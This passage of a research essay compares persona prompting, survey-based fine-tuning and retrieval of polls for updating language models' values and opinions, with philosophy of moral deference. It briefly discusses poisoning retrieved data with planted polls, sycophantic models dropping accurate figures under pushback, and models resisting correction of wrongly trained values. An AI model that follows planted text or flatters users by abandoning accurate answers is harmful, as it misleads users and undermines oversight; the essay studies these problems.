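With one way of writing the persona, β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, so the odds rose about 52-fold. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, a 3 percent increase in the odds that could easily be due to chance. Other ways of writing the persona gave sycophancy coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32, some of which were statistically significant but still small. A second persona, designed to increase self-control, changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

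These results depend on an assumption about which behavior should follow from a trait. Han and colleagues chose sycophancy because agreeable people tend to conform, but a model could be warm and cooperative without changing its answer to a moral dilemma. They also tested only models that do not reason at length before answering, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

The results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that facts given in a prompt did affect related tasks. This may be because a fact like a baking temperature determines what to write in the code for an oven, while a trait like "agreeable" leaves open what to do in a dispute. If so, a poll about a specific practice should influence a model's behavior more than a general description of a country's values, though nobody has tested this with retrieved polls.

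A suitable test would assign the model a value and observe its choices without asking about the value itself. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses scenarios with four actions, each expressing a different value, and tests separately whether a model can select the action that matches an assigned value and whether it adopts that value. A developer could run the same scenarios with and without a poll in the context.

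### Training on survey answers

Training on survey answers might also change only what a model says about itself. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect extends to judgments about particular situations. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity, and asked three small open models to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated them. They then trained separate copies of each model, each to give one value the lowest rating and keep the original ratings for the others. They also trained a control copy on the same questions with all the original ratings.

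The training worked on new survey statements. Ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a person who has just paid off their debts refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares strongly about financial security would probably side with the writer, so a model trained to value security less should become more likely to blame them. The researchers measured this with a score called probability gain:

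PG = Σ wᵢ × (pᵢ − cᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the trained model's probability for verdict i, and cᵢ is the control model's. The weight wᵢ is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares less about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the remaining one. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong" in the loan example, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, or 20 percent. The score is therefore about twice the number of points that move between opposite verdicts.

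The table gives the average gain for the values that appeared in enough posts.

| Value trained down | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
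| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Survey training usually changed the models' judgments in the expected direction, but often by only a few points. For conformity, none of the three models' judgments changed as expected, even though their survey ratings for it had fallen.

Wording explains part of that failure. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint, while statements for the more successful values more often described something a person does. When the researchers rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions, the gain became positive in all three models, at 2.0 to 3.6 percent. Rewriting statements about other values in terms of restraint weakened their effect. This may matter for evening messages. A model trained on "send routine messages in the morning", which is an action, might apply it more reliably than a model trained on "do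 not contact staff at night", a restraint with a similar meaning.

In text-based adventure games, models trained to value achievement less also scored fewer points. Training models to value power less had mixed effects. The games and the Reddit test both offered fixed choices, so neither shows how the models would give open-ended advice. The Reddit test also relied on GPT-4o to label the value each post involved, although human reviewers generally found its labels reasonable.

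The paper's title and abstract are now more cautious. *Survey-to-Behavior*, the original version, reported "substantial shifts" in behavior, while the revised abstract emphasizes that the effect depends strongly on the model and the value.

The researchers chose the ratings themselves instead of using real public opinion, and trained each model to give them as its own. The experiment suggests that a developer could turn survey results into training data and change a model's conduct somewhat, but it did not compare this with putting the same results in the prompt. The training might also affect values the developer did not mean to change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines this spread across 66 values and reports that methods based on the values' descriptions hardly predicted it, with a correlation of 0.05, while the best methods based on activations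 reached 0.45.

### Is it a defect to recite?

When a model reports public opinion, developers should mostly want it to recite the opinion rather than hold it. A model that presented the majority's view as its own would leave out who holds that view and when they were asked. The model should also revise its report if a user supplies a newer poll or shows that the old one left out shift workers, which would be harder if it held the old figure deeply.

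Training can also blur the difference between learning that people hold a view and adopting it. *Social Priors* (2026) cites evidence that models can adopt claims from training documents even when the documents mark them as false. If opinions work the same way, a model trained on articles about a majority view might adopt that view, even if the articles carefully attribute it to the majority.

A model that withdraws an accurate figure because a user asks "Are you sure?" has failed even as a reporter. It should keep the figure unless the objection contains evidence, in which case it should reconsider. Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test could help check whether a model keeps its figure, since the test contains only an unsupported claim that authoritative sources disagree. To check whether the model reconsiders when it should, a developer would need a separate test with real counterevidence.

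Reciting an opinion is a defect when the developer wants the model to hold it. Suppose a company decides that its assistant must not help managers punish employees for ignoring messages at night. A manager might argue that the team has agreed to be available, that the case is exceptional, or that the poll behind the rule is biased. If the rule depends on a poll in the prompt, the model may drop it in response to these arguments. Slocum and colleagues' debates and Maiya and colleagues' persona tests both suggest that prompted material is vulnerable in this way.

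A commitment in the prompt also fails when the prompt is missing. The model may pass part of a task to another copy of itself without including the poll, or a long conversation may push the poll out of the context. Software can solve much of this problem by adding the rule to every request. Adding the rule doesn't solve the problem of persuasion, because the rule is already present when the user argues against it. To address persuasion, the developer needs to train the model or add a check outside it that blocks the action.

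Training a value deeply into a model is dangerous if the value is wrong, because a model that resists every argument for dropping a mistaken rule is harder to correct than one that only recites the rule. This is a reason to train in only a few strong commitments and to leave contested majority opinions in the context, where a developer can replace them.

### Moral deference

Philosophers have a similar debate about people who take their moral views from others. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Most people would happily follow the map, but many feel that something is wrong with getting a moral belief from the moral app, even if the answer is correct.

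In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that such a person may gain moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why evening messages are wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the facts, identify the facts that support the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Hearing the right answer does not give someone these abilities, which people usually develop through practice.

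Hills adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change. If the shopkeeper does it only because someone said it was right, the action is right but lacks moral worth, because the shopkeeper is not responding to the reasons that make it right. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation and considers artificial moral advisors as test cases.

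Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Julia Markovits compares moral testimony to medical advice. A patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's recommendation seems to act for a good reason, even without understanding how the medicine works. Hills replies that this comparison makes it hard to explain what the expert has that the patient lacks. Paulina Sliwa argues that the standard examples seem odd because they involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing the innocent is wrong. She finds their ignorance troubling but thinks they are sensible to ask. According to McGrath, Williamson attributes the discomfort to a local cultural preference for autonomy.

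Sometimes deference is clearly better than independent judgment. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognize it. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should accept their judgment. A language model may be in a similar position toward groups that its training text covers poorly. It might do better to rely on what members of such a group report than on its own estimate, although a national poll would not be the right source.

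Howell's distinctions between kinds of deference help separate different uses of a poll. A survey in which employees report that evening messages disturb their sleep is evidence about consequences, and relying on it raises no special moral problem. Howell would find it somewhat more troubling if a model that already values both rest and flexibility used a poll to see how people balance them. The most troubling case is a model that treats evening messages as wrong only because most people do, since it would take the value itself from the majority.

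*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation for the discomfort. It argues that deferring to someone on a moral question seems suspicious for the same reason that deferring to a peer does, where a peer is someone no better placed to know the answer. Poll respondents are mostly peers. A large number of them would be stronger evidence if they made mistakes independently, but people in the same society often make the same moral mistakes.

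The parallel with models has limits. Moral worth and virtue belong to agents who can act for reasons, and people disagree about whether a language model can. A developer who only wants good advice may also not care whether the model deserves credit for it.

But Hills also values understanding for a practical reason, because it helps a person judge new cases correctly. This benefit applies to a model whatever its moral status. In the sick nurse case, a model that can use the reasons behind the poll may recognize that patient safety outweighs interrupting someone's rest.

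A developer could test a model for the abilities Hills lists. They could give the model the poll, ask why people might object to evening messages, and then change the facts, for instance by adding on-call pay, to see which objections the model drops.

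## Retraining compared with retrieval

A developer who wants a model to keep a value under pressure, or to apply it when the context contains no poll, may have to change the weights. Retraining can also serve a simpler aim, which is to report opinion accurately. Researchers have trained models on poll results, the answers of groups that a model represents badly, and advertising records.

### Training on poll results

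Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The data gave separate results for 22 groups, such as people in the South and people who did not finish high school. For each question and group, the training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey result and the model's prediction:

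KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the group that chose option i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for that option. The divergence is zero when the two match, and it is largest when the model gives a low probability to a common answer. If 35 percent of people accept evening work messages and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.70, the divergence is 0.35 ln(0.35/0.70) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.30), or about 0.26. If training lowers the probability to 0.45, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

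The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys outside the training data. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
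|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the group | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Prompt adds five similar poll results | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Giving every option the same share would produce a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents would produce a distance of 0.031. The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternative, but the reduction calculated from its printed figures is 32 to 40 percent.

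The middle row compares retrieval directly with retraining. Software used cosine similarity to the test question to choose the five poll results from the same collection that the researchers used for training. The retrieved results made all four models slightly worse. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which another organization runs, retrieval helped two models and hurt two, while fine-tuning helped all four.

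The comparison probably favors training, because the models had no post-training and had to read and write the percentages in JSON, a data format that Suh and colleagues suggest may have hurt the results. Evi-DA, which used newer models and a more elaborate prompt, got most of its improvement without training.

Training the three smaller models on a quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement, so a developer may not need thousands of recent polls. Fine-tuning also taught Llama 2 7B to distinguish between groups. After training, its answers for people with different levels of education differed roughly as real people's answers do, which they had not done before. Dierking and colleagues found that fine-tuning toward one view made models harder to steer, so the variety of views in the training data probably matters. The paper leaves open whether fine-tuned models can follow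 opinion as it changes.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, trained separate copies of LLaMA 7B to match 128 value profiles from the European Social Survey. On a values questionnaire, the trained copies had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.146 to 0.196 for models given the same profile in the prompt. But copies trained only to write arguments, without questionnaire-style items, had an error of 0.182, so much of the advantage came from training on a format similar to the questionnaire's. Each profile also needed its own training run, whereas a prompt can supply a different profile for every request.

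### Correcting one group at another's expense

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests a quicker fix. The researchers had models answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, rating how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. For each model, they picked the five kinds of people it represented worst and trained an adapter on those people's most common answers to nonreligious questions.

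For the Polish model Bielik 11B, the five worst-represented groups were all American. Training took under 14 minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the error for these groups by an average of 16.8 percent. It also increased the error for Chinese respondents by an average of 50.2 percent, because the adapter made answers more religious regardless of country. After training, the five worst-represented groups were all older Chinese people. The average change across the 58 groups outside the training data was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the increased error for Chinese respondents.

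The researchers trained the Qwen3 4B adapter on five Chinese groups, but the error rose for four of them. All of these results concern a single survey question. Training on the most common answer also discards the disagreement within each group, which may have made the adapter's effect cruder.

### Training on advertising records

Surveys are slow, so *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's public ad library, which is continually updated and records the age, gender and US state of the people who saw each ad. The researchers turned about 1.5 million ads into 50 million training examples, with tasks such as predicting which group an ad would appeal to most or rewriting it for a different group. They reasoned that behavior reflects opinion, and found that groups with similar responses to ads also gave similar answers to Pew polls. The correlation was 0.87 for regions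 and 0.65 for age and gender groups.

On surveys from March to August 2023, after the original models' knowledge cutoffs, the trained models scored 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 100 higher on alignment with public opinion than the ordinary chat versions. The same models gained more, 1.2 to 4.6 points, on the full set of Pew surveys, most of which are older. The training therefore seems to have improved the match with American opinion in general, and the results don't show that newer ads taught the models what had changed.

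Ad records also reflect whom advertisers paid to reach. Bhattacharyya and colleagues corrected for the size of each group but not for targeting, so a large campaign could skew the data even if no records were faked.

### Which stage of training sets a stance

A developer who retrains a model must choose which stage of post-training to change. Supervised fine-tuning sets most stances, and Bhatia and colleagues found that these resembled the stances in the training examples. Of the relevant examples they sampled, about 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. A developer can update a stance by changing these examples, but a later update meant only to improve instruction-following could change it back.

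Preference training is less predictable. The researchers had another language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked one side as better. They then compared three algorithms on a small Llama 3 model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) hardly changed the model's stance on immigration, because it penalizes departures from the starting model. SimPO, which only requires the better answer to be more likely than the other by a set margin, raised the probability of support by 0.15, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it by 0.53.

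When the researchers marked opposition to immigration as the better answer, DPO moved the model only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance. The model was initially unlikely to oppose immigration, and DPO works best on answers a model is already fairly likely to give. This is a problem for value updates, which are most needed where the model's existing stance is far from current opinion.

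With ordinary preference data, DPO raised the probability of supporting immigration by only 0.02, but PPO raised it by 0.11 and SimPO by 0.18, both more than with the contrasting pairs. On climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

### The cost and side effects of a larger update

Updating a commercial model can take far more than fourteen minutes on one processor. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. The project took three months from the first experiments with that model, and total development cost about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

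Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London also produced Snowdon, a version of the same model realigned to different values. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, and its overall average barely changed, from 73.0 to 73.6. But its score fell from 95.9 to 78.8 on adversarial safety tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, and from 70.6 to 56.3 on a test of legal work. Thomson scored 93.4 on the safety tests, so a large retraining project doesn't have to cause such losses.

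Training on opinion data can change how a model performs on unrelated tasks. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on Pew questions and reduced its average error on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. The model then did worse in almost all of 15 sampled subjects on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the letters A, B and C made the model less sure of its answer when only one letter was right. A copy trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* improved on the same test but began telling jokes without punchlines. Bhatia and colleagues found no loss on standard tests after fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume either outcome without testing.

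### The two methods side by side

The table compares the methods when retrieval leaves the weights unchanged.

| | Retraining | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 14 minutes for the adapter in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, three weeks for Thomson's final run, plus testing | An article can reach a model within hours of publication, but wave 7 of the World Values Survey took years |
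| Cost | Up to $450,000 for the final run that Chen and colleagues describe | No training, but a digest of wave 7 for one country adds about 13,000 words to each request |
| Reversibility | Simple if the developer kept the old weights or can remove an adapter, hard for one opinion within a larger update | Deleting a poll ends its direct effect on later answers |
| Auditability | No record links an answer to its training data, and the average hid Bielik's errors on Chinese respondents | A log shows what the model searched for but not why, as with Grok 4 |
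| Exposure to manipulation | Planted text takes longer to work but lasts until someone changes the weights | One planted text per question succeeded 88 percent of the time in a test by Hu and colleagues |
| Side effects | Snowdon lost 17 points on safety tests, and Jo's model lost general knowledge | Limited to answers that receive the data, though five poll results made all four of Suh and colleagues' models worse on Pew questions |
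| No data retrieved | The new stance remains, as in Bhatia and colleagues' tests, which supplied no polls | The model returns to its old estimate because its weights have not changed |

The entries on manipulation depend heavily on the data source. A developer who retrieves only from official survey files is less exposed to manipulation than one who trains on web pages, but fake survey respondents can affect both methods.

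### How old the information is

A single update can be quick and still leave users with old information, depending on how often updates happen. Suppose a developer retrains a model once a year and releases it six months after its knowledge cutoff. The cutoff is 6 months old on the day of release and 18 months old just before the next model replaces it. If people ask questions evenly throughout the year, the average age is

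6 + 12/2 = 12 months

Now suppose that a pollster repeats a question every three months and publishes the result one month after the interviews. The developer updates the index monthly, so a new poll waits half a month on average before the model can retrieve it. It then remains the newest poll for about three months. The average age is

1 + 1/2 + 3/2 = 3 months

These figures assume that all interviews take place on one day, every update happens on schedule, users switch to the new model immediately, and the search always finds the newest poll.

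Retrieval loses its advantage when polls are rare. With P months between polls, the average age is 1.5 + P/2, which reaches 12 months when P is 21. If pollsters ask a question only every five years, the average age is 31.5 months, even if they publish within a month.

The 12-month figure also makes retraining look better than it is, because it is based on the date of the newest training text, while the model learned opinions from all of its training text. Daryani and colleagues found that models' estimates best matched survey rounds 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In the example of evening messages, acceptance fell from 60 to 35 percent in ten years, or 2.5 points a year. At that rate, the nine-month difference between the two averages corresponds to a change of about 1.9 points, less than the 3-point margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people. A five-year lag corresponds to 12.5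 points. Retrieval may therefore help mainly by counteracting the influence of older text on a model's estimate, which works only if the model follows the poll.

Retraining does not have to be annual. If a developer trained an adapter on each quarterly poll and spent a month training and testing it, the average age of the data would be 1 + 1 + 3/2 = 3.5 months, almost as low as with retrieval. But the developer would have to check every quarter whether the update had made the model worse at representing other groups or at other tasks. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep training models after release, points out that the traditional method of training on human feedback cannot add an update without rerunning the whole process.

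### Three cases

If a journalist asks how many adults in a country find evening work messages acceptable, and a recent poll exists, retrieval is the better method because the model can give the figure with its date and source. Retraining could at best teach the model the same figure, which would be out of date after the next poll.

Training is more useful than retrieval when no poll has covered a question. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned models on Brazilians' choices between pairs of policy proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted the same people's other choices better than a rule that assumes people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their side of politics. A similar model could estimate opinion on such a question, as long as it labels the answer as an estimate.

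Advice is harder when local norms have shifted. A manager who has just moved to the country might ask a chatbot to draft a staff handbook. The request doesn't mention evening messages, so a search based on its wording may not find the poll. The draft might then tell staff to answer messages at any hour, as was normal when people wrote most of the training text. Retraining could change this default, but Bielik's results suggest that a correction for one country can spread to others. A better solution is to train the model to recognize that a handbook depends on local norms, search for them, and leave the decision to the manager.

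The third case is a limit on the model's conduct, such as a company's rule that its assistant must never help managers secretly read employees' private messages. The rule has to hold even when the model doesn't search, a manager argues against it, or a poll finds that most managers consider the practice acceptable. Retraining suits this case better than retrieval because Slocum and colleagues found that claims learned in training usually survived challenges better than claims in a prompt. A planted document also can't simply replace a rule learned in training. But Snowdon's lower safety scores show that a value update can weaken a model's defenses, so the company should test the retrained model before relying on it.

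### Combining the two

These cases suggest that commitments that should change slowly belong in the weights, while opinion that changes quickly belongs in the context. If the two conflict, the commitment takes priority. A new poll could then change the advice in the handbook but not the rule about private messages.

The slow commitments also need occasional updates that don't erase the rest. *Beyond Static Models* describes a general training objective for this purpose, which in simplified form is

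total loss = loss on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier behavior − γ × use of stored preferences

Developers train the model to make the total as small as possible. A larger λ protects older commitments but makes new ones harder to learn. The last term, weighted by γ, is optional and rewards the model for drawing on a record of past preferences. Wu and colleagues describe a related technique in which developers mix old training examples with new ones so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills.

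Developers can also make changes to the weights adjustable. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes an adapter that keeps the original and realigned predictions available in one model, so an operator can choose how much of the change to apply. Suppose the original model accepts evening messages with probability 0.70 and the realigned model with probability 0.35. Averaging their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives a probability of about 0.53. The operator could phase in or reverse a change without retraining, but the halfway setting would match neither the old poll nor the new one.

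Retraining and retrieval can also be combined by training a model to use retrieved opinion data well, as Evi-DA partly did with reinforcement learning. Suh and colleagues call prompting and fine-tuning complementary, because a prompt determines what information the model receives and fine-tuning determines how it uses that information.

A developer could go further by pairing the same question with a poll showing 35 percent in one example and a poll showing 60 percent in another, so that memorizing either figure would not earn a reward in both. In some examples, the model would earn a reward for giving the date of an old poll, pointing out that a national poll doesn't match a question about managers, or looking for the missing polls when it has only the three highest of ten. The examples should also include planted polls, so that the model doesn't learn to trust every figure in its context.

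### Who decides what goes where

Someone still has to choose which values go in the weights and which go in the context. A value in the weights is protected from public opinion until the next retraining, while one in the context can change with the next poll. For example, either placement favors one side in a dispute over the privacy of employees' messages. Employees might consider this privacy a right that no majority should remove, while employers might call it a workplace custom that should follow public opinion.

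How fast opinion has changed is a poor guide to which values a developer should put in the weights. A developer who trained in only the stable values could build in a prejudice that has lasted for generations. Protections that people have good reason to keep would depend on current polls if they were only a few years old.

Supporters of the combined design can reply that every model already contains such choices, some accidental, as with WildChat and Alpaca. A published list of commitments, with reasons and a procedure for changing them, would at least let people object. This is a good argument for having a list, but the question of who should write it remains open.

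A deliberative poll could ask the public which answers a majority should be able to change, rather than what the answers should be. The majority would then be setting its own limits, a problem many constitutions address by requiring more than a simple majority for amendments. A developer could similarly require two-thirds support in two deliberative polls, held a year apart, before removing a protection from the weights.
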